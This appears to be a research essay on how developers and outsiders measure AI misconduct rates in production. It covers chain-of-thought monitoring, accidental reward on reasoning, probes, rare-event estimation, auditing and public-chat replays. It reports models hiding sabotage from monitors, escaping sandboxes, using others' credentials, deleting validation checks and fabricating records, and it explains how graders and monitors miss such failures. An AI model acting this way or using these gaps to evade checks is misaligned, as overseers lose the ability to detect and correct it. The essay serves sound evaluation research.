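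This argument is much less reassuring for the failures that production evaluations usually count. Inventing an architect's name or leaving out a "probably" takes no planning, so a model can do either without revealing it in its chain of thought.

Reasoning could also remain long but come to carry meanings that readers can't see. Anthropic checked for this, though only on mathematics problems, by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it was apparently not relying on meanings hidden in the exact wording.

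The model does some computation entirely in its internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview benefits slightly when meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" replaces its reasoning, because processing the extra text gives it more opportunities to compute. The benefit is limited because the model can't use the filler to build one step of reasoning on another.

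A different architecture might remove that limit. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that repeats internal processing without writing out each step, and says this makes its reasoning less legible. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra can control its reasoning better, but those changes could still have made the reasoning less informative.

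### Keeping rewards away from the reasoning

Training can also teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning. If the reward depends partly on the chain of thought, a model can get a higher reward by misbehaving while leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company has seen this in experiments and therefore has a policy against grading the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

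In the same post, OpenAI admits that it had accidentally broken the policy. A new automated check found that graders had seen the reasoning during part of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, several fast "Instant" models and two smaller models. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

This lapse involved GPT-5.4, the model with the most detailed published production rates. GPT-5.2 Thinking is not on OpenAI's list, so comparing the two models' misconduct rates means comparing models whose reasoning OpenAI trained differently. If the error made GPT-5.4 less likely to mention its doubts, the model could have concealed uncertainty more often than GPT-5.2 Thinking even though the measured rate barely changed. There is no evidence that this happened.

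Redwood Research, an outside group, assessed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI had found that access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the affected graders' scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said its evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the models.

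His remaining concern is rare thoughts that standard tests could easily miss. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those and received a lower reward each time, that would affect only 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, because the total amount of training is so large. OpenAI considers this unlikely but did not share its reasons, and the scale of its training is commercially sensitive.

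Anthropic has had several similar lapses. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. It later found that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, computer use through a graphical interface, and a small set of science and technology tasks. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

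Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two further cases, one in Opus 4 and a smaller one in Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that auditing 100 random inputs to the reward system would probably have caught the largest error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the audit would include at least one affected episode more than 99.9% of the time. It would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. As a more sensitive check, Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning and seeing whether the reward changes.

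A model's reasoning may not stay readable even if the developer never grades it. Rewarding a model for how its answers look can also change how it reasons, and a model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit that model's habits. Redwood's reviewer thinks both effects could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning. Training a model to give honest-sounding answers could therefore reduce deception while making the remaining deception harder to detect.

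Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. If he is right, grading both companies' models with the same instructions would tend to favour Anthropic's, even if both groups concealed uncertainty equally often.

### How well graders do without the reasoning

The best evidence that graders might not need the reasoning comes from Williams and colleagues' test on public chats, which used 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error of the predicted misconduct rates from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.115).

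This result is encouraging for outside researchers, who usually can't see the reasoning, but it doesn't show that they can do without it. If the reasoning made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur 11.5% of the time (the *p*-value). A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from a disadvantage about 0.6 times the size of the observed benefit to a benefit about 2.6 times the observed one, so the test doesn't rule out a large benefit. These multiples apply to the statistical penalty being tested and don't translate directly into factors of error.

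The average can also hide large losses of accuracy in the categories that need the reasoning most. Suppose the predictions for eight kinds of misconduct are each wrong by a factor of 2.5. If removing the reasoning doubles the error for fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty and leaves the other six unchanged, the average rises to 3.1, as it did in the study. The published averages do not show whether this happened.

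Forecasts based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 are also noisy, regardless of what the grader can see, because people now use ChatGPT differently. The resulting errors can easily hide a difference between two graders. A more direct test would run both graders on the same recent production answers and have people label a sample for each category.

Two graders can also produce similar rates while flagging different answers. If a grader that can't see the reasoning misses 100 deceptive answers and wrongly flags 100 honest ones, the errors cancel out in the total. The forecast would still look accurate, but the flagged answers would be a poor guide for anyone trying to fix the model.

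Finally, the researchers compared both sets of forecasts with production rates measured by graders that had read the reasoning. The experiment shows how closely one can approximate those rates without reading the reasoning.

### Other ways to find the same failures

Tool logs are the simplest substitute for a readable chain of thought when the model's actions leave a record. In OpenAI's broken-search test, the tester knows the search tool was unavailable and only has to check whether the model admits this in its final message. When OpenAI told Astra to hide sabotage from its monitors, the monitors that could see its actions caught far more sabotage than those that could see only its reasoning.

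Logs are less useful when an honest mistake looks the same as a deliberate one. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the skill or underperformed on purpose. Logs also contain little evidence about what information the model had when it answered from memory.

Logs can help check a grader that relies on the reasoning. An evaluator could use them to identify 200 false claims about tools from an old model and 200 from a new one, then give the grader only the reasoning and answers. If the grader caught 160 of the old model's false claims and 80 of the new model's, its recall on this kind of claim would have fallen from 80% to 40%. Those figures might not apply to fabricated facts, which may leave different signs in the reasoning.

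Experiments can provide some evidence about a model's intent without access to its reasoning. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra produced no false labels, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. The model could evidently label the data correctly, although the warning may have made it more careful as well as more honest. Apollo also warned that low rates of misconduct in its tests were not strong evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because the model often wrote that it was being tested.

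To check facts recalled from memory, an evaluator could have the model answer the same question many times. If a model names six different architects in ten attempts, it probably doesn't know who designed the library, however confident each answer sounds. But a model that always invents the same name would pass this check.

A developer could also train its model to confess by asking for a separate account of what it did and rewarding accuracy. OpenAI lists confessions among the methods that could supplement or replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Simply asking a model afterwards calls for caution, because Apollo found that Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections when questioned. Anthropic has trained Mythos Preview to admit what went wrong, using situations in which the misconduct had already happened. To use such admissions in a production rate, a developer would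 need to know what share of failures the model admits and how often it confesses to something it did not do.

Researchers can also look for signs of misconduct in the model's activations. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns which activation patterns accompany a behavior such as making a false statement. There is good evidence that activations contain information missing from the text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's tools detected signs that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, although it didn't mention this in its reasoning. That result is about suspicion of tests, so it doesn't establish that a probe could count fabricated facts in ordinary conversations.

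Probes have some of the same weaknesses as graders that read the reasoning. A model trained against a probe might learn to avoid triggering it while still misbehaving, and Anthropic says it avoids training on activation monitors for this reason as well. Probes also need labelled examples. For fabricated facts, the most obvious source is a model that still writes down when it is making something up. A developer could use such a model to compare probes with these graders, but a later model may represent the same information differently. If its reasoning is also less readable, checking whether the probe still works will be much harder.

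## What sampling can and cannot show about catastrophic risk

Production evaluations work best on failures that appear many times in a sample. A catastrophic failure, such as an agent wiping a hospital's records or a chatbot giving a working recipe for a nerve agent, may matter even if it happens only once in a billion answers. Most samples will contain no case of it, so the evaluator has to work out how much evidence a count of zero provides.

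### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a perfect grader reads *n* random turns and finds no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 700,000 turns, roughly the size of the GPT-5.4 sample, the bound is 0.43 failures per 100,000 turns, or one in 233,000. A service that gives a billion answers a day could still have about 4,300 failures a day.

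Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which they say is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Sample sizes have to grow quickly as failures become rarer:

| True frequency of the failure | Chance that 700,000 turns contain at least one case | Turns needed for a 95% chance |
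|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 7% | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.07% | 3 billion |

Real graders also miss failures. If a grader catches a fraction *r* of them (its recall), the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). With a recall of 80%, 700,000 clean turns are consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 187,000, and with a recall of 10%, one in 23,000. Recall is hardest to establish for catastrophic failures, because nobody has a large collection of real ones to test a grader on. OpenAI's coding monitor, for example, underrated more than half of the serious cases after OpenAI removed their descriptions from its instructions. If a type of failure leaves no sign that the grader can detect, recall for it is zero and a clean sample puts no bound on its rate.

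A developer can avoid sampling error by running a monitor on all its traffic, as OpenAI does when outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. But this finds a rare failure only after it has happened, and only if the monitor recognises it.

### The threshold for new failures in the GPT-5.4 study

The zero-count bound applies to a failure that someone has already described to a grader. For failures that nobody had described, Williams and colleagues set a separate threshold of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 turns in their third registered hypothesis.

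They assumed that their audit would find any new kind of failure that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also assumed that there were at most ten such kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. The threshold *θ* is then the rate at which a failure has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times:

$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta)<10]=\frac{0.05}{10}$$

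The solution is a rate that would produce 20 cases on average. A failure that occurred ten times on average would be too rare, because it would occur fewer than ten times in 46% of samples.

The audit's clean result supports the hypothesis only if the audit detects anything that occurs ten times in 700,000 turns, or once in 70,000. The only published test of the audit's sensitivity is calculator hacking, which was far more common. At GPT-5.4's rate, 700,000 turns would contain about 246 cases.

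A much weaker audit could have passed that test. An audit that detects only one case in ten, and needs three detections to identify a pattern, would almost certainly find calculator hacking from 246 cases. But it would miss a failure at the registered threshold about 68% of the time, compared with 0.5% in the calculation.

An evaluator could test the assumption directly by planting ten examples of an unfamiliar failure in the sample without telling the people who run the audit. Repeating this with different failures would estimate recall at the frequency that matters and show whether the audit groups scattered cases as one kind of misconduct. Twenty cases of a new failure could go unnoticed if the audit split them into four groups of five.

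The rule of ten also suits common failures better than catastrophic ones. Under the registered procedure, a new failure that occurred nine times would not have counted against the prediction. That is reasonable for a quirk like calculator hacking, but nine attempts to disable a monitoring system would call for an investigation.

### Sampling more heavily where failures seem likely

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of their method could estimate rarer risks by skewing the sample towards likely failures and then correcting for the skew. Stratified sampling is one way to do this. Importance sampling is more general, because every turn can have its own chance of selection:

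$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here *p* is the chance of drawing turn *x* from ordinary traffic, *q* is the chance of drawing it in the skewed sample, and *y* is 1 if the answer fails and 0 otherwise. A turn that the evaluator made 50 times as likely to be drawn counts for one-fiftieth as much.

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of turns as risky. The evaluator grades 50,000 marked turns and finds 25 failures, then grades 50,000 unmarked turns and finds none. Marked turns make up half the sample but only 1% of traffic, so each failure among them has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The 25 failures therefore contribute 0.5 per 100,000 turns to the estimated overall failure rate.

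The evaluator found no failures in 50,000 unmarked turns, which gives an upper bound of 6 failures per 100,000 turns. Because this supposedly safe traffic makes up 99% of the total, it could contribute up to 5.9 failures per 100,000 turns to the overall rate, about twelve times the 0.5 found in the risky traffic. A single failure among the unmarked turns would add 1.98 to the overall estimate, raising it from 0.5 to about 2.5.

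A simple random sample of 100,000 turns would probably have contained zero or one failures. If it had contained none, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3 per 100,000, about half the bound from the stratified sample. The stratified sample is much better for finding failures to study, but a worse basis for claiming that few exist. To bring the bound on the unmarked part down to 0.5 per 100,000, the evaluator would have to grade about 594,000 turns from that part.

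The full name of OpenAI's LASER tool, Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, suggests that it works in a loop. Simple classifiers would score conversations using embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's content), reasoning models would examine the promising ones, and their verdicts would improve the next round of classifiers. Such a loop should become good at finding failures like those it has already found, but it could keep missing other kinds.

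### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

A replay usually generates one answer per conversation, but a model can give many different answers to the same prompt. Some prompts that look safe after one answer have a small chance of producing a harmful one.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. The requests were direct and used no jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

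Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. Then they sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it.

For example, suppose the original model has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a request harmfully, and the unsafe version does so half the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the weighted estimate of the original model's rate is (250/5,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answers about 95% of the time.

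The method works poorly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the two versions similar, for instance by letting the unsafe version write only the start of an answer and having the original model finish it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The brute-force comparison used 10,000 answers per request, too few to check estimates far below one in 10,000.

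They also found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator with a precise estimate for one wording may therefore know little about how the model will respond when thousands of users ask for the same thing in their own words. For estimating the rate of harmful answers across a whole service, covering many real prompts is usually more important than knowing the exact risk of a few.

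Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimates of much rarer events, but in a far simpler setting. They gave small language models random strings of text and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token. They had already run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, so they knew the true frequencies, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be much use.

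The most accurate methods used importance sampling over the inputs, steering the random text towards strings that made the target token more likely. Other methods extrapolated from the model's activations. One of these splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

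Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure, which may be practically impossible. They compare this to searching for an input to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. It is possible to estimate how often a chosen string would occur, even though finding an input that produces it is infeasible. A model that misbehaves only after a secret password would pose a similar search problem.

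Their results are far from a usable estimate of catastrophic risk. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the rare event was a single token, while the failures that worry researchers may involve long plans and many actions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by searching for rare events in the activations of trained language models.

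### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test prompt, they measure its elicitation probability, the chance that an answer will show the failure. They then look at how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts and extend the trend to a larger number of prompts.

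Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The researchers found that, for large *n*, this roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx A\,n^{-\beta}$$

where *A* and *β* are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one in a million chance of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a one in 10,000 chance. The formula then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a chance of at least 1.7%. The test could have produced no failures, and the forecast would still warn of some after release.

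Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on prompts asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than generating many answers. Across sets of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that it should have fixed.

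Researchers also forecast the combined risk from many prompts, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance of at least one failure is 39%.

The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. This assumption is weakest when people try to misuse a model, because they can change their approach once they see what fails. The method requires a tail that rises smoothly. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one rare trigger, every test prompt without the trigger has an elicitation probability near zero, so there is no upward trend to extend.

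### Limits that a larger sample does not remove

A production rate depends on how often a model has the opportunity to misbehave and on what it does with the opportunity. If *o* is the share of turns that offer an opportunity and *c* is the chance that the model takes it, then

$$\text{rate}=o\times c$$

Suppose a perfect grader finds no sabotage in 700,000 turns. If one turn in 1,000 gave the model an opportunity to commit sabotage, the model takes such opportunities at most about 0.43% of the time. If fewer than one turn in 233,000 did, the same result is compatible with a model that takes every opportunity.

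A model's past rate of harmful behavior can be a poor guide to its future rate when a product changes. For example, a model might always copy confidential files to an outside server when it has access to both, but currently have that access in only one session in 50 million. A new product that gives this access in one session in 1,000 would raise the rate of copying 50,000-fold without any change to the model. Even a perfect measurement of the old traffic would have shown a rate close to zero.

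A strategic model poses a harder problem, because it might choose when to misbehave based on how likely it is to get caught. Wu and Hilton discuss a hypothetical model that looks for signs of whether it is still in training and behaves well only while it is. To detect such a model, they suggest constructing a distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model could encounter after release. An evaluator would then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour across that distribution, and would need a definition of catastrophe that the model could not meet by accident. None of the methods they tested comes close to making such an estimate for a realistic model and task.

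New capabilities, such as booking travel, also create opportunities that don't appear in conversations with older models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that stratified sampling would not solve this problem if the old prefixes do not adequately exercise the new ability. Weighting can only increase the influence of relevant conversations that already exist. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, which a short replay would not have shown.

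Very different kinds of harm can also produce the same failure rate. Suppose a service handles a billion turns in a month, and one user has a 100-turn conversation in which the model helps plan an attack. Those turns add 0.01 failures per 100,000, as much as 100 mildly rude replies to 100 different people. A random sample of 700,000 turns has only about a 7% chance of including any turn from the dangerous conversation. If it does, that turn may contain an innocent-looking question about train times, and a grader that doesn't know how the conversation ended could easily pass it.

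Existing safeguards can make a model look safer than it is. If a filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 attempts by a model to send private data outside a company, an evaluator who counts only completed leaks will find one for every 1,000 attempts. If a software update disables the filter, leaks could become 1,000 times as common. Counting blocked attempts would reveal some of this risk, but not how far the model would have gone. Turning off the safeguards in live use would show this, but would expose users to the harm.

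### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Production evaluations can still help assess serious risk. They can rule out gross misconduct in ordinary use. If a model tried to sabotage users' work in one of every 10,000 answers, 700,000 turns would contain about 70 attempts, and even a fairly poor grader would probably flag several. Some severe harms are also common enough to measure. For example, the grader flagged unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns.

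Rates also make a developer's claims easier to check. A statement that a model is "well aligned" is hard to refute, but the registered prediction about new kinds of misconduct gave a threshold, a sample and a time window, so the audit could have shown it was false.

A more ambitious argument is that common, minor deceptions can reveal faults in training that might also cause serious misconduct. If training rewards a model for claiming to have finished its work, the model may learn only to exaggerate its progress, or it may learn a broader lesson, such as to use any available means to satisfy whoever checks its work. Exaggeration would mostly waste users' time, but the broader lesson could be dangerous in an agent with access to important systems.

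Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a training fault can spread in this way and lead to severe misbehaviour elsewhere. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained on flawed tasks cheated on them and went on to help with a terrorist plot when a grader was visible. But this doesn't establish that a model that lies about tools in 200 of every 100,000 answers is more likely to cause a catastrophe than one that does so in 65.

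To test that claim, researchers would need to compare many models, measuring minor deceptions in production and severe misconduct in separate experiments. The study by Williams and colleagues was not designed to do this. OpenAI's replays of its own coding sessions allow a few comparisons, though even the severe misconduct in them was far from catastrophic. The results are mixed. Minor and severe misconduct both fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 minor misconduct rose while severe misconduct did not.

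Minor deception could also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk in the models that cause the most concern. A model hiding a dangerous goal would have good reason not to tell small, easily discovered lies. An increase in minor deception is still worth investigating as a possible training fault, but a decrease is weak evidence that catastrophic risk has fallen.

### Adversarial auditing

Adversarial auditing searches for dangerous behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. OpenAI gives its auditor agents a large amount of computing power. The agents alter a task or environment, then use the model's response to plan their next attempt. They create the opportunities in the earlier formula, so they can study a model's choices in situations that ordinary users rarely or never produce.

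The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to complete tasks and removing validation checks that blocked their progress. They also found models trying to escape a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new test, which it can use to compare models and check whether a fix works. It also tests whether its safeguards would detect and contain the misconduct. OpenAI plans to make auditing a central part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

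However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. An auditor might need 5,000 attempts to construct a situation in which a model invents records. That situation could arise every day in some offices, or be so contrived that it never arises anywhere.

Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures that are too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others because it tries the wrong kinds of input or stops before reaching the worst case. Wu and Hilton report that training a model to fix the failures found by one search method generally transfers poorly to failures found by other methods. An audit that finds no failures gives no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound, because that bound depends on random sampling and an auditor's attempts are not a random sample of what users do.

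Evaluators can sometimes turn an audit into an estimate. Wu and Hilton show that a search method can serve as importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate how likely each input was under the search and how likely it would be in real use. They could calculate both for their random strings, but nobody can calculate the exact probability that a user will ask for a particular database repair on a server with particular broken permissions.

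A cruder approach is to measure separately how often an agent has an opportunity to misbehave and how often it then does so. Suppose auditors find that an agent sometimes borrows a colleague's credentials when its own don't work. An evaluator could search the logs of real sessions for permission errors and find them in 200 of every 100,000. She could then replay a random selection of those sessions many times with simulated tools. If the agent borrowed credentials in 1% of the replays, the estimated rate would be 2 per 100,000 sessions. An ordinary random sample would need about five million sessions to find 100 cases. The estimate would still miss borrowed credentials in sessions without a permission error, and it would be wrong if the agent noticed that the tools were simulated and behaved differently as a result.

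## How outsiders can check a laboratory's rates

OpenAI draws the sample of ChatGPT conversations, writes the grader's instructions, runs the grader and publishes the result. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because the conversations are private and OpenAI hides the raw reasoning that some of its graders read. This matters even if everyone at the company is honest, because honest people make mistakes. Williams and colleagues miscopied a failure rate for GPT-5.2 and eventually caught the error themselves, but nobody outside OpenAI had the data to find it.

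### Replaying public conversations

An outsider can replay public conversations instead of private ones. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about a million chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. They removed names and other personal details before release.

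Williams and colleagues tested how well WildChat can replace private data. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in production. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, versus 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

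Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two of the same researchers, extended the test to o3 and GPT-5 in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They report that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A WildChat estimate of 20 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 220 per 100,000. This is precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but often not to choose between two models. More encouragingly, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the replays at about the same rate as in production, although the WildChat conversations were at least 18 months older than the model.

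An outsider would probably get less accurate results than OpenAI did. The company ran the replays with all its production safeguards and used its own graders, while an outsider would normally have to use the API, without ChatGPT's instructions and filters. Hiding the reasoning from the grader also roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others. The earlier answers in each conversation came from OpenAI models, so a newer OpenAI model may continue them more naturally than Claude or Gemini would. Williams and colleagues also checked the predictions only against ChatGPT traffic. Only 6.7% of WildChat's sampled English conversations were about coding, so it could be a poor guide to failure rates for a company whose customers mostly write software. The researchers say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behavior of OpenAI's models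 especially well, and they encourage other laboratories to run the same check.

WildChat's users were unusual too. They didn't need an account, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6% of their messages, mostly for sexual content. One jailbreak prompt appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Developers can also train on public conversations, as Zhao and colleagues did to build their own model. A model trained on WildChat may answer its prompts better than it answers prompts from new users.

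For agents, WildChat is a much weaker substitute. The average conversation has about 2.5 turns, and 3% of those OpenAI sampled consist only of a greeting. Replaying conversations like these reveals little about whether an agent would, for example, delete the wrong database.

Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories they consider most relevant to agents. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misconduct, which include those six. Since an error factor can't be below 1, the six could average at most about 4.5. The 37 may be a misprint or come from a different kind of average. They also found larger errors for these categories in a statistical test, but the test gives more weight to common failures, and the six include the four most common failures in GPT-5.4's traffic.

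WildChat-4.8M offers newer public data, running to July 2025, but the later part has huge spikes in daily conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, therefore used only conversations from before September 2024.

Public prompts allow comparisons between companies, which private logs don't. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and asked an OpenAI model to flag any answer it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

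### What independent groups have measured

Outsiders can also study conversations that users donate. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories. Among 202,590 conversations, they found 15,555 about health. They graded the answers with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview so that no OpenAI model would judge OpenAI's answers.

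In each country, between 20.6% and 26.3% of the health conversations contained at least one high-risk answer, such as one with unsafe dosage advice or no advice to see a doctor. More than half of the users in every country had received at least one such answer. These figures are much higher than OpenAI's rates but not directly comparable, because the researchers counted conversations instead of turns, looked only at health, and used a broad definition of risk. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, so they may not be typical users even in their own countries.

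The grader's validation was fairly weak. One researcher read a sample of conversations and linked each of the 128 high-risk ones to a specific fault. But someone who knows that the grader flagged a conversation may find a fault more easily, and the check could not measure how many bad answers the grader missed.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also gave the grader a profile of each user, drawn from that person's earlier conversations, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, fitness advice that is fine for most people can be dangerous for someone who mentioned a month earlier that they had just had an operation. A grader that reads one de-identified conversation at a time, as OpenAI's does, would miss this. Some of the increase could come from the grader giving higher risk ratings whenever a profile contains medical information. Giving it another user's profile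 would be a useful control.

The study also found that high-risk answers became more common with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. The increase could reflect a change in the questions, or longer conversations, which have more answers that could be high-risk. Having all the models answer the same questions would remove that ambiguity.

In Europe, researchers can ask people to request their chat histories under data protection law. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated histories obtained this way. The files show which model produced each answer, so outsiders could estimate separate rates for recent models. But participants needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded occasional users.

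Data that covers several developers is harder to find. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) analyses 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, all labelled by the same moderation classifier rather than each company's own grader. But the conversations date from 2023 and come from sites where people were trying out and comparing chatbots.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) gives results for newer models on test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers 42.7% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 22.7% and DeepSeek V3 17.2%. Like OpenAI's scores on challenging prompts, these figures aren't rates in ordinary use. The ranking also varies by topic. Gemini did better than DeepSeek on self-harm but much worse on substance abuse.

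A random sample of real conversations may give misleading rates if some kinds of conversation were removed first. For *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), researchers removed immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit from WildChat, then drew 100,000 of the remaining conversations at random. Their sample can show how ordinary requests go wrong, but it would give far too low a rate for sexual content.

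Outsiders can also work from a company's published percentages. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to estimate how often ChatGPT responds well in one kind of sensitive conversation, but had to work around figures that OpenAI gave only as graphs or relative changes. To extend the estimate to other chatbots, it also had to assume that people use them as they use ChatGPT. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini.

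None of these projects reproduces a rate that OpenAI has published. That would require access to the company's own traffic.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question them.

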